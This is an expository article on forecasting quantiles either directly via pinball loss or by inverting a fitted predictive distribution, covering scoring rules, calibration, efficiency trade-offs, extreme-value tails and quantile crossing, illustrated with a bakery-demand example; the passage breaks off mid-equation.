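# Forecasting quantiles directly or reading them from a full predictive distribution

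## The two ways to forecast a quantile

A quantile forecast gives a value that an uncertain quantity will stay at or below with a chosen probability. For example, tomorrow's demand has a one in ten chance of exceeding its 0.9 quantile. Shops can use quantiles to decide how much to stock, and banks track a quantile of their possible losses, called value at risk. Forecasters can either train a model to output the quantile itself (direct quantile forecasting) or forecast the outcome's whole probability distribution and compute the quantile from it (distribution forecasting).

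Suppose a bakery decides how many loaves to make for tomorrow by forecasting the 0.9 quantile of demand. On ten comparable days customers asked for 70, 80, 85, 90, 100, 100, 105, 110, 120 and 140 loaves. The direct way is to choose the number with the smallest average pinball loss, a lopsided penalty explained below. Every number from 120 to 140 ties for the smallest. The distribution way might be to assume that demand follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, estimate its mean as 100 and its standard deviation as 19.4, and find the point with nine tenths of the curve's area to its left, which is 124.8. This gives a single answer where the data alone leave a range of twenty loaves, but the answer depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and ten days of data are too few to check that assumption properly.

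The cumulative distribution function (CDF) $F(y)$ gives the probability that the outcome is at or below $y$. Its slope is the density $f(y)$, which is high where outcomes are likely. The quantile function $Q(\tau)$ is the inverse of the CDF. It takes a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and returns the value at which $F$ reaches that level. Demand for loaves comes in whole numbers, so its CDF rises in steps and can skip 0.9. The general definition in *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) therefore uses the smallest value whose CDF is at least $\tau$. Under this definition, the 0.9 quantile of the bakery's ten days is 120, the lower end of the tie. Forecasts normally depend on inputs $x$ such as the weekday, the weather or last week's sales, and $F(y \mid x)$ and $Q(\tau \mid x)$ denote the CDF and quantile function for a day with those inputs.

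### Training on pinball loss

For a forecast $q$ at level $\tau$ and an outcome $y$, the pinball loss is

$$L_\tau(y,q)=\tau\,\max(y-q,\,0)+(1-\tau)\,\max(q-y,\,0).$$

Take level 0.9 and a forecast of 100. If demand turns out to be 110, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If demand is 90, the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Falling short by ten loaves costs nine times as much as overshooting by ten, which pushes the best forecast upwards. How far up follows from the expected loss,

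$$\mathbb{E}[L_\tau]=\tau\int_q^\infty (y-q)f(y)\,dy+(1-\tau)\int_{-\infty}^q (q-y)f(y)\,dy .$$

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $q$ is $-\tau\,(1-F(q))+(1-\tau)F(q)$, which simplifies to $F(q)-\tau$. This is negative when $F(q)$ is below $\tau$ and positive when it is above, so the expected loss falls until $q$ reaches the quantile and rises afterwards. For the bakery, raising the forecast by one loaf adds 0.1 to the loss on each day when demand is lower than the forecast and subtracts 0.9 on each day when it is higher. These changes cancel out when demand is lower on nine days in ten. On the ten recorded days, the average loss is 7.5 for a forecast of 100, 5 for 110, 4 for anything from 120 to 140, and 5 again for 150.

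At level 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, and the median minimizes its expected value. The loss is also called quantile loss, quantile score, check loss, tick loss or lin-lin loss. It belongs to a larger class, whose general form Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024) give in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*: $y$ and $q$ are replaced by $g(y)$ and $g(q)$ for some increasing function $g$. A forecaster can therefore train on the logarithm of demand, convert the answer back, and still target the same quantile, although with limited data the estimate will differ somewhat from one trained on demand itself.

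The method goes back to *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978). Statisticians could already write a sample quantile as the solution of a minimisation problem, and Bassett and Koenker extended that problem to a linear model, where the quantile is a weighted sum of the inputs. Any model that can minimise a loss can replace the weighted sum. For instance, *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a deep neural network and a large set of economic and financial indicators to forecast quantiles of the unemployment rate one month ahead.

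A forecaster who wants several quantile levels can fit a separate model for each, or fit one model with an output for each level and add up the losses. The loss doesn't keep the outputs in order, so the predicted 0.9 quantile can be lower than the predicted 0.8 quantile, a fault known as quantile crossing.

### Forecasting a distribution and inverting it

The forecaster usually starts by choosing a family of distributions, such as the normal for a continuous quantity or the negative binomial for counts, and makes its parameters depend on the inputs. For the bakery, both the mean and the standard deviation might be higher on Saturdays. Fitting the model means choosing those dependences so that the distributions score well on past outcomes. The forecaster then inverts the fitted CDF to get the quantile. For a normal distribution, the 0.9 quantile is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations, so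 a Saturday with mean 130 and standard deviation 25 has a 0.9 quantile of 162, and a Tuesday with mean 95 and standard deviation 15 has one of about 114. Finding a quantile at any other level takes a similar calculation and no further training.

To fit a predictive distribution, the forecaster needs a way to score it against a single number, the outcome. The standard requirement is that the score be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they actually believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report whose journal version appeared in 2007, set out the general theory of such scores and proposed using them to fit models as well as to judge forecasts.

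The log score is the negative logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it equals

$$\log\sigma+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log 2\pi .$$

A small $\sigma$ lowers the first term but makes the second large when the outcome is far from the mean, and the best $\sigma$ balances the two. Minimising the total log score over past data is maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a statistical model.

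The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast CDF with the CDF of a forecaster who knew the answer, which is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz .$$

A lower CRPS is better, and the score is in the same units as the outcome. If the bakery forecasts a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 19.4, and customers ask for 110 loaves, the CRPS is 6.5 loaves. A forecast of exactly 100, with no spread, would have a CRPS of 10 loaves, which is its absolute error.

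The log score needs a density, which causes problems for quantities such as rainfall that are often exactly zero. Forecasters can also game it. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in Southampton that scored densities on outcomes that could take only certain values, and the log score encouraged entrants to put artificial spikes on those values. The CRPS uses the CDF and has neither problem.

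The quantile can depend considerably on which score is used to fit the distribution. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure over the North American Pacific Northwest, each with 48-hour forecasts from five runs of a weather model. They turned each set of five into a normal distribution centred on the average of the runs, with a standard deviation $r$ times that of the runs. The runs differed less from each other than from the observed pressure, so $r$ had to be above 1. The log score was best at $r$ = 2.41 and the CRPS at $r$ = 1.62, so a 0.9 quantile from the log-score fit lies about one and a half times as far above the centre as one from the CRPS fit. Gneiting and Raftery point to records where the five runs nearly coincided. The log score gives an enormous penalty when the outcome falls far outside a very narrow distribution, and only a large $r$ prevents this.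 If the assumed shape were right, both scores should give nearly the same $r$ with this many records. The gap is therefore a sign of misspecification, meaning that the assumed family does not contain the true distribution.

A predictive distribution need not be a single textbook curve. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, survey a wide range of forms, most of which are versions of these:

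- One parametric family. The model outputs the few parameters that fix the curve. DeepAR, a recurrent neural network, outputs those of a normal distribution for continuous quantities or of a negative binomial for counts.
- A mixture, which is a weighted sum of several curves and can have two peaks, say for days with and without a street market nearby. A numerical search finds the value at which the combined CDF reaches 0.9.
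- Probabilities over bins. The model splits the range of outcomes into intervals and gives each a probability, and the forecaster adds these up from the bottom until the total reaches 0.9.
- Simulated samples. The model generates, say, 1,000 possible outcomes, and the 900th in order of size is the 0.9 quantile. If each sample is a whole simulated week, the samples also give quantiles of the week's total, which separate daily quantiles do not.

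The term "distributional regression" means different things in different fields. Many statisticians use it for the method above, in which every parameter of an assumed distribution depends on the inputs. In econometrics, the same term, or "distribution regression", often means estimating the CDF itself at several cut-off values, which Chi and colleagues trace to Foresi and Peracchi (1995). The bakery would fit one regression for the probability that demand is at most 100, another for at most 110, and so on, and look for the point where these probabilities pass 0.9. "Threshold regression of the CDF" is a clearer name for this approach. Besher and colleagues add to the confusion by classifying quantile regression as distributional regression and putting DeepAR under a different heading.

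### From one level to all of them

The CRPS has a second formula, which ties the two ways together:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1 L_\tau\big(y,Q(\tau)\big)\,d\tau .$$

The CRPS is twice the pinball loss of the forecast's own quantiles, integrated over every level. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves this by a change of variables, but swapping the order of two integrals also works. At a value $z$ below the outcome $y$, the squared gap in the CRPS is $F(z)^2$, which is the integral of $2\tau$ over levels from 0 to $F(z)$. Level $\tau$ is in that range only when $z$ is at or above $Q(\tau)$, so integrating over $z$ gives $2\tau$ times the distance from $Q(\tau)$ up to $y$. Above the outcome, the squared gap is $(1-F(z))^2$, and the same step gives $2(1-\tau)$ times the distance from $y$ up to $Q(\tau)$. These contributions add up to twice the pinball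 loss at level $\tau$.

In practice, forecasters often approximate the integral using a finite set of levels. *CRPS Learning* (2021) averages the pinball loss over an evenly spaced grid and doubles the result, and mentions the 99 percentiles as a popular grid. For the bakery's normal forecast and an outcome of 110, this method gives 6.6 with 99 levels and 7.0 with the nine levels 0.1 to 0.9, compared with the exact value of 6.5. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) instead joins the losses at neighbouring levels by straight lines, with zero loss at levels 0 and 1. With the same nine levels and the same doubling, this gives 6.3. These differences are small, but as large as many of the gaps between competing models, so CRPS figures computed from quantiles are comparable only if they use the same levels and summing rule.

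Gneiting and Raftery describe a more general score that weights the pinball loss at each quantile level before integrating over the levels. Putting all the weight on 0.9 gives the pinball loss at 0.9, and weighting every level equally gives the CRPS, up to the factor of two. Models that output nine or ninety-nine quantiles fall between these cases. As the weight is spread over more levels, the score depends on more of the distribution. Two forecasts with the same 0.9 quantile get the same pinball loss at that level, however different they are elsewhere. The log score is not one of these weighted scores, because it depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome.

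Some recent models are hard to assign to either way. The general-purpose model for tabular data in *TabICLv2* (2026) joins quantiles with straight lines to form a quantile function and computes its CRPS exactly, segment by segment. Besher and colleagues describe a method built on regression trees that uses the pinball loss to fit the quantile function at all levels together and can then generate samples from it. Conversely, Tyralis and Papacharalampous note that the CRPS of a set of $K$ samples is a sum of pinball losses, with the $k$-th smallest sample used as the quantile at level $(k-0.5)/K$. The methods at the two ends of the range still differ clearly, because fitting a normal distribution by maximum likelihood requires an assumption about shape that training a single quantile does not.

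### Calibration and sharpness

A quantile forecast at level 0.9 is calibrated if, over many forecasts, 90% of outcomes fall at or below it. A distribution forecast should pass that test at every level. Calibration is necessary, but a forecaster can achieve it while knowing very little about any particular day. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) therefore proposes that forecasters make their distributions as concentrated, or sharp, as they can while staying calibrated.

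They illustrate this with an artificial weather system. Each day's state $\mu$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and forecasts that outcome distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and forecasts the long-run distribution every day, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 0.9 quantile is $\mu$ + 1.28 and the climatological forecaster's is always 1.81. Outcomes exceed each quantile one time in ten over the long run. But the probability of exceeding 1.81 is 38% when $\mu$ is 1.5 and about 1 in 2,000 when $\mu$ is −1.5. A bakery that stocked by the climatological forecast would often run out on busy days and throw bread away on quiet ones, even though it ran out on only one day in ten overall.

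Pinball loss and CRPS both distinguish the two forecasters. In this system, the average pinball loss at level 0.9 is 0.176 for the ideal forecaster and 0.248 for the climatological one. The average CRPS is 0.56 and 0.80, respectively. Both scores are 41% worse for the climatological forecaster, who is calibrated but vague.

Choosing the narrowest forecast with the right overall coverage is no substitute for a score such as the pinball loss. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose variability changes over time and compared three kinds of 95% interval on 100,000 forecasts. All three covered 95% of outcomes to within a tenth of a percentage point. The narrowest had an average width of 3.79, against 4.00 for the interval between the true 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles, because it shrank to a single point when the series was most variable. The interval score adds the pinball losses of the two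 endpoints and scales up the sum, so lower is better. The true quantiles scored 9.55, against 10.64 for the narrowest interval.

A low pinball loss does not guarantee calibration either, if the model is too rigid. In the sea-level pressure data, 90% intervals covered 90% of outcomes when $r$ was 2.11, but the interval score was best at 1.72, where the intervals were too narrow to cover that many. The same multiplier applied to every record, so widening the intervals enough to cover the worst misses would have made them needlessly wide elsewhere. A model that can add a constant to all its quantile forecasts avoids this problem on its training data. Choosing the constant that minimises the pinball loss makes the derivative found earlier, $F(q)-\tau$, zero on average, so the share of outcomes at or below the forecast is as close to $\tau$ as the number of observations allows.

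## Theory: how precisely each way estimates a quantile

The error in a quantile estimated from past data comes from variance, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next, and bias, which is the difference between the estimate's average over samples and the true quantile. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Fitting a full distribution usually gives a lower variance than estimating the quantile directly, because every observation helps determine the curve, but it adds bias if the curve has the wrong shape. Direct estimation has little bias in large samples.

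The simplest case has $n$ independent outcomes from one distribution and no inputs. Minimising the average pinball loss then gives the sample quantile, such as the 120 loaves in the bakery example.

### When the assumed family is right

Suppose the outcomes are normal with variance $s^2$. The share of them that falls at or below the true quantile $q$ varies around $\tau$ with variance $\tau(1-\tau)/n$, as any proportion does. Dividing an error in this share by the density $f(q)$ turns it into an error in the quantile. Where outcomes are sparse, the CDF is nearly flat, so a small error in its height shifts the quantile a long way. For large $n$ the variance of the sample quantile is therefore about

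$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n\,f(q)^2}=\frac{\tau(1-\tau)\,s^2}{n\,\varphi(z)^2},$$

where $z$ is the quantile of the standard normal distribution at level $\tau$ and $\varphi$ is its density.

A forecaster who fits a normal distribution instead takes the estimated mean plus $z$ estimated standard deviations. The mean has variance $s^2/n$ and the standard deviation has variance of about $s^2/(2n)$. With normal data the two errors are independent, so the variance of the fitted quantile is about

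$$\frac{s^2\,(1+z^2/2)}{n}.$$

The table gives both variances in units of $s^2/n$. The ratio is the fitted quantile's variance divided by the sample quantile's.

| Level | Sample quantile | Fitted normal | Ratio | Observations the sample quantile needs to match a normal fitted to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 157 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 1.82 | 0.62 | 160 |
| 0.95 | 4.47 | 2.35 | 0.53 | 190 |
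| 0.99 | 13.94 | 3.71 | 0.27 | 376 |
| 0.995 | 23.79 | 4.32 | 0.18 | 551 |

A ratio of 0.27 means that a normal distribution fitted to 27 observations is as precise as the sample quantile of 100 observations. The ratio hardly changes between the median and the 0.9 quantile, then falls quickly at higher levels. If a bakery has records for 100 days and demand has a standard deviation of 20 loaves, the standard errors (the square roots of the variances) at level 0.9 are 3.4 loaves for the sample quantile and 2.7 for the fitted normal. At level 0.99, they are 7.5 and 3.9.

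These formulas are approximations for large samples. Jorion's (2005) slides on value at risk, *Risk in Financial Reporting*, give simulated standard errors for comparison. For the 0.01 quantile of normal data with standard deviation 1, which by symmetry is as hard to estimate as the 0.99 quantile, the simulated standard error was 0.409 with 100 observations and 0.170 with 500. The formula gives 0.373 and 0.167, which are about 9% and 2% too low. At level 0.05, it is within 3% even with 100 observations. However, simulations by Dowd and Cotter in *Evaluating the Precision of Estimators of Quantile-Based Risk Measures* suggest that large-sample normal approximations might be unreliable at the sample sizes common in risk measurement.

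### When the family is wrong

Now let the outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has many small values and a long upper tail. Its true 0.95 quantile is $\ln 20$, or 3.00. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the 0.95 quantile of a fitted normal tends to 1 + 1.645 ≈ 2.64. This is about 0.35 too low, and more data will not remove the bias.

The density at the true quantile is 0.05, so the variance of the sample quantile is about 0.95 × 0.05 / (0.05² × n) = 19/n. The variance of the fitted quantile is no longer 2.35/n, because that formula assumed normal data. An occasional very large outcome raises both the estimated mean and the estimated standard deviation. The mean has variance 1/n, the standard deviation about 2/n, and their covariance is about 1/n. The fitted quantile therefore has variance (1 + 2z + 2z²)/n, which is 9.7/n. The two methods have equal mean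 squared errors when

$$\frac{19}{n}=\frac{9.7}{n}+0.123,$$

which gives $n\approx 75$. Below that size the wrong model still wins. With 30 observations its mean squared error is 0.45, against 0.63 for the sample quantile. With 300 observations the sample quantile's error is 0.06 and the normal's is 0.16. Fitting an exponential distribution would have beaten both at any of these sizes, with a variance of 9.0/n and no bias.

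The figure of 75 is rough. For exponential data, the exact formula for the sample quantile's mean squared error gives 0.28 with 75 observations and 0.22 with 80, while the approximation gives 0.25 and 0.24. The exact error drops so sharply because the sample quantile is the fourth-largest of 75 outcomes but the fifth-largest of 80.

The break-even sample size also depends heavily on the quantile level. At 0.9 the true quantile is 2.30 and the normal fit tends to 2.28. These happen to be so close that, by the same formulas, the normal fit is more accurate up to about 4,900 observations, even though it is the wrong model. At the median the true value is 0.69 and the normal fit tends to 1.00. Both methods have variance 1/n there, so the bias makes the normal fit worse at every sample size. A forecaster who needs only one quantile therefore can't judge an assumed family by its overall fit alone.

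Ranking the methods by expected pinball loss gives the same order in large samples. The expected loss has zero slope at the true quantile $q$, and its second derivative there is the density $f(q)$, so a small error $e$ in the quantile raises the expected loss by about $f(q)e^2/2$.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved a much more general version of this trade-off. They consider decisions that minimise an expected cost, such as stocking a shop, where the best stock is a quantile of demand. A decision-maker can minimise the average cost over past data, which for stocking means using the sample quantile, or fit a family of distributions by maximum likelihood and choose the best decision under the fitted distribution. A compromise is to keep the family but choose its parameters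 by the cost of the resulting decisions.

If the family contains the true distribution and there is enough data, maximum likelihood performs best, followed by the compromise and then the sample-based decision. If the family does not contain the true distribution, the order is reversed. These rankings apply to more than the average excess cost. With the right family, maximum likelihood is also the least likely of the three to exceed any given amount of excess cost.

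Real families are usually somewhat wrong. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case by letting the distance between the true distribution and the family shrink as the sample grows. If the distance shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, sampling noise dominates and maximum likelihood does better. If it shrinks more slowly, bias dominates and the sample-based decision does better. At exactly $1/\sqrt n$ the two sources of error are comparable, and which method does better depends on how the truth departs from the family. Some departures barely affect the decision, much as assuming a normal curve barely affected the estimate of the 0.9 quantile of exponential data.

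Simulated stocking problems in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gave a similar result. Assuming an exponential distribution was much more harmful than assuming a normal one when demand was close to normal, but assuming a normal was not significantly worse when demand was close to exponential. One likely reason is that the normal has separate parameters for its centre and spread, while the exponential has only one for both.

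### Modelling the quantile or the CDF with inputs

When the forecast depends on inputs, threshold regression of the CDF is a middle option between estimating a single quantile and fitting a full parametric curve. *Distributional vs. Quantile Regression* (Koenker, Leorato and Peracchi, 2013) compares it with quantile regression. In the paper's main model, the outcome is a linear function of one input plus an error that is independent of the input. The error follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal.

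Quantile regression fits a straight line at each quantile level. Threshold regression fits a logistic regression for the probability that the outcome falls below each of several cut-offs, then inverts the resulting CDF. Both models are correct in this setting, so in large samples the methods differ only in variance. But unlike quantile regression, threshold regression requires the shape of the errors to be known.

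The variance formulas explain where each method does well. The logistic regression weights each observation in proportion to $F(1-F)$, where $F$ is the probability, given the observation's input, that the outcome falls below the cut-off. An observation that was almost certain to fall on one side therefore carries little information. If the input explains most of the variation, most observations are of this kind, and threshold regression makes little use of them. Quantile regression gives every observation the same weight, proportional to $\tau(1-\tau)$. That weight is small at extreme levels, where threshold regression has an advantage because a cut-off that is extreme for one value of the input may be near the middle of the distribution for another. If the input explains nothing, all the weights are equal and the methods are equally precise.

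For an input spread evenly over an interval, quantile regression had its largest advantage when the input explained 90% of the variance. Threshold regression would then need about 6.6 times as many observations to be equally precise. Threshold regression had its largest advantage when the input explained half the variance, where quantile regression would need about 4.6 times as many. As the input explains less of the variance, threshold regression is more precise over a wider range of quantile levels, but the difference in precision between the methods shrinks.

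Koenker and colleagues also simulated 1,000 samples each of 100, 500 and 2,500 observations. When the input explained 90% of the variance and was at its middle value, threshold regression's mean squared error at the median was 4.3 to 4.6 times that of quantile regression. When the input explained 10%, the ratio was between 0.83 and 1.17 at every quantile level and input value they tabulated. Those levels run from 0.1 to 0.9, so the simulations provide little evidence about the extreme quantiles where threshold regression should do best.

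Their theorem on relative efficiency shows that, in large samples and with both models correct, the method that estimates a quantile more precisely also estimates the CDF more precisely at the matching point. The variance of either method's CDF estimate is $f(y \mid x)^2$ times the variance of its quantile estimate, and this factor cancels when the two methods are compared. If quantile regression is twice as efficient for the quantile, it is also twice as efficient for the probability, even though it targets the quantile directly.

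Quantile regression can easily lose this advantage, however. In another experiment, the errors were 63% more spread out in one group of observations than in the other, and the fitted models allowed for the difference. At level 0.3, with the input at its middle value, threshold regression had a mean squared error a third to two fifths as large as quantile regression's.

Leorato and Peracchi (2015), in *Shape Regressions*, went on to make both models slightly wrong. Their misspecification shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, so bias and sampling noise stay comparable, and they average the errors over the values of a single input. They tried four departures from the logistic model:

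- The spread of the errors grows with the square of the input. Both methods are biased, but quantile regression has the smaller bias and variance.
- The models leave out a squared term in the input. Threshold regression has a larger variance but a sufficiently smaller bias to win overall.
- The errors are a mixture of logistic and heavier-tailed ones. Quantile regression has no bias and a smaller variance, so it wins, although the bias of threshold regression is surprisingly small.
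- The straight-line relationship holds for a transformed version of the outcome. Threshold regression has no bias here, while quantile regression can have one.

Simulations in *Comparing Distribution and Quantile Regression* (Leorato and Peracchi, 2015) agree with these large-sample calculations. Across the four cases, quantile regression tends to have lower variance, and the argument for threshold regression is its lower bias under some kinds of error. A forecaster rarely knows in advance which kind of error is present, so comparing the methods on held-out data is a better guide than either result.

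### Why extreme levels are hard to estimate directly

About $n(1-\tau)$ of $n$ outcomes lie above the quantile at level $\tau$. In three years of daily data, that is about eleven days for the 0.99 quantile and one for the 0.999 quantile. Retailers that aim to meet demand 97–99% of the time have between four and eleven days a year above the target quantile. If the forecast depends on inputs, even fewer of these days are relevant, because demand on a busy Saturday in December is of little use for forecasting demand on an ordinary Tuesday.

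Training on the pinball loss at level 0.999 therefore depends on very few observations. The estimate can depend on whether the sample includes one exceptional day. Above level $1-1/n$, the sample quantile is the largest outcome, so with 100 observations the estimates at 0.995 and 0.9999 are identical. A fitted distribution gives different estimates at those levels, but they depend on a part of the curve that can barely be checked against the data.

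The shape of the tail also affects how precise the sample quantile is. In Jorion's simulations of 99% value at risk with 100 observations, the standard error was 17.6% of the quantile for normal data. It was 23.4% when the distribution was skewed towards large losses and 9.3% when it was skewed the other way.

The size of the error also becomes hard to judge. Chernozhukov showed in *Extremal quantile regression* that if the number of observations beyond the quantile stays fixed as the sample grows, the estimate does not become normally distributed, so the usual confidence intervals are unreliable. Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val report in *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) that the standard bootstrap, which re-estimates the quantile on resampled data, fails too. They suggest dividing the number of observations expected beyond the quantile by the number of inputs, and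 using extreme-value formulas when the result is below about 20 to 40. The overview *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) puts the limit at 15 to 20 for continuous inputs and 30 as a general rule.

With 1,000 observations, a limit of 15 corresponds to level 0.985 with one input and level 0.85 with ten. Few people would consider 0.85 extreme. These rules concern confidence intervals, and a quantile estimate beyond the limit may still be useful.

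### Fitting a distribution to the tail alone

Extreme-value methods use direct estimation where there is enough data and a fitted distribution beyond that. They rest on a theorem about exceedances, the amounts by which outcomes pass a high threshold $u$. Under mild conditions on the tail, the distribution of exceedances approaches a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

$$P(Y\le y \mid Y>u)\approx 1-\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

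The scale $\sigma$ sets how spread out the exceedances are, and the shape $\gamma$ sets how heavy the tail is. A positive $\gamma$ means very large values are relatively common, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative $\gamma$ means outcomes have an upper limit. *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021) notes that no other non-degenerate distribution can arise as the limit, which is a strong reason for choosing this family.

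Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, describe how to use this result with inputs:

1. Choose a level $\tau_0$ that is high but leaves plenty of data above it, such as 0.9, and estimate that quantile by ordinary quantile regression.
2. Subtract this quantile from each outcome, keep the positive differences, and fit $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ to them, usually by maximum likelihood. Both parameters can depend on the inputs.
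3. Compute the quantile at the more extreme level $\tau$ from

$$\hat Q(\tau\mid x)=\hat Q(\tau_0\mid x)+\frac{\hat\sigma(x)}{\hat\gamma(x)}\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau_0}{1-\tau}\right)^{\hat\gamma(x)}-1\right].$$

When $\gamma$ is zero, the added term becomes $\sigma$ times the logarithm of $(1-\tau_0)/(1-\tau)$. For the exponential data used earlier, the 0.9 quantile is 2.30 and $\sigma$ is 1, so the formula gives the true 0.99 quantile, 2.30 + ln 10 = 4.61. If a normal curve were fitted to all the data, its estimate would approach 3.33 as the sample grew. The tail method avoids this error because the many small outcomes do not affect the shape of its tail.

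It also reduces the variance. With 1,000 exponential outcomes, 100 of them above the threshold, the estimate of the 0.99 quantile has a large-sample standard error of about 0.25, compared with 0.31 for the sample quantile. At level 0.999, where the true value is 6.91, the standard error is about 0.76, while the sample quantile has a root mean squared error of 0.91. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the shape $\gamma$. If the forecaster knew that $\gamma$ was zero, the standard error would fall from 0.76 to 0.47.

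With 100 exceedances, the estimate of $\gamma$ has a standard error of about 0.1 in this example. An estimate of 0.2 instead of zero, a difference of two standard errors, would increase the distance from the threshold to the 0.999 quantile by 64% if the scale stayed the same. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025), which applies the method to climate simulations, fixes $\gamma$ at zero to make the extrapolation more stable. This lowers the variance but may introduce bias, and it could badly understate the extremes if the true tail is heavy.

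Lowering the threshold also involves a trade-off, since it gives more exceedances and less variance but may worsen the Pareto approximation, because the theorem describes only the far tail. An illustration in *Extremal Random Forests* (2022) uses 2,000 observations, with the 0.8 quantile as the threshold and the 0.9995 quantile as the target. About 400 observations exceed the threshold, and only one is expected to exceed the target.

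Machine-learning models mainly help to model how the tail depends on the inputs. Engelke and colleagues describe methods that use random forests, gradient boosting or neural networks to let the scale and shape vary with many inputs, and use the Pareto formula to extrapolate. *Modern extreme value statistics for Utopian extremes* (2023) describes an entry to a data challenge that asked for 50% confidence intervals for the 0.9999 quantile at 100 combinations of inputs. The entry likewise used a flexible quantile regression to set the threshold and extrapolated with a generalised Pareto tail fitted above it.

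## Theory: quantile crossing and the cost of many levels

The calculations above treat one quantile at a time. A forecaster who wants several quantiles of the same outcome also has to keep them in order, and may have to train a model for each. A fitted distribution avoids both problems, because its CDF never decreases and inverting it at another level takes almost no time.

### Why quantiles cross

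Suppose the outcome is $y=x+(1+0.5x)u$, where $x$ is an input and $u$ is standard normal noise. For positive $x$, outcomes become both higher and more spread out as $x$ grows. The quantile at level $\tau$ is

$$x+(1+0.5x)\,z_\tau=z_\tau+(1+0.5z_\tau)\,x,$$

where $z_\tau$ is the standard normal quantile. Each level therefore has its own straight line. The 0.9 line is 1.28 + 1.64$x$ and the 0.1 line is −1.28 + 0.36$x$. At $x$ = 10 they give 17.7 and 2.3. Further left they come closer together, and at $x$ = −2 the lines for all levels meet. At $x$ = −3 the 0.9 line gives −3.64 and the 0.1 line gives −2.36, which is the wrong order.

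These are the exact lines, so the crossing is not due to estimation error. Any two lines that are not parallel meet somewhere, and a linear model needs lines with different slopes whenever the spread depends on the input. Crossing matters only if it happens at inputs that can occur, as Sottile and Frumento (2021) point out in *Parametric estimation of non-crossing quantile functions*. If $x$ is always positive, the crossing at $x = -2$ is harmless.

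*Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) distinguishes crossing caused by the model's form from crossing caused by noise. If the form is the cause, the fitted quantiles would cross even with unlimited data. In the example, the true quantile curves bend at $x$ = −2 and stay in order, but the model can fit only straight lines. The paper recommends a more flexible model in such cases, such as one that includes the square of the input. If noise is the cause, the model can represent the true quantiles, and more data would eventually separate the estimates.

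Sottile and Frumento simulated data in which crossing came from noise alone, because the true quantiles were linear in five positive inputs and never crossed. They fitted a separate quantile regression at each level, using 1,000 simulated data sets of each size. The table gives the average share of observations for which any predicted quantiles were out of order.

| Levels checked | 300 observations | 600 observations |
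|---|---|---|
| 19 (0.05 to 0.95) | 38% | 13% |
| 99 (0.01 to 0.99) | 99% | 96% |
| 999 (0.001 to 0.999) | 100% | 100% |

Estimated quantiles cross more often on a finer grid because the gap between neighbouring quantiles shrinks faster than the error in estimating it. If the levels are $\Delta$ apart, the gap is roughly proportional to $\Delta$ and its standard error to $\sqrt\Delta$. In a linear model with $n$ observations, $p$ coefficients and noise that does not depend on the inputs, the gap at a typical observation is about $\sqrt{n\Delta/p}$ standard errors wide. With 300 observations and six coefficients, that is 1.6 standard errors for levels 0.05 apart and 0.7 for levels 0.01 apart. Many crossings on a fine grid are tiny, and Sottile and Frumento suggest ignoring crossings that appear only when levels are 0.001 apart, unless there are more than 1,000 observations.

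Long records do not always solve the problem. The same authors modelled daily temperatures at Kandalaksha, in northern Russia, from 1912 to 2018, with flexible curves for the season and the long-term trend. Ordinary quantile regression gave crossed quantiles on 45% of days for the minimum temperature and 35% for the maximum. Across the Arctic stations they studied, crossing was worst in the tails and when they extrapolated into the future, which was the model's purpose.

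### Sorting the predictions

The simplest repair is to put the predicted quantiles in ascending order. If the bakery's model forecasts 121 loaves at level 0.8 and 118 at level 0.9, sorting gives 118 and 121. This lowers the total pinball loss whatever demand turns out to be.

To see why, write the pinball loss as

$$L_\tau(y,q)=\tau(y-q)+\max(q-y,0).$$

The second term does not depend on the level, so moving a forecast $q$ from level $t_1$ to a higher level $t_2$ changes its loss by $(t_2-t_1)(y-q)$. Now let $q_1$ be the forecast at $t_1$ and $q_2$ the forecast at $t_2$, with $q_1>q_2$. The crossed total minus the swapped total is

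$$\begin{aligned}
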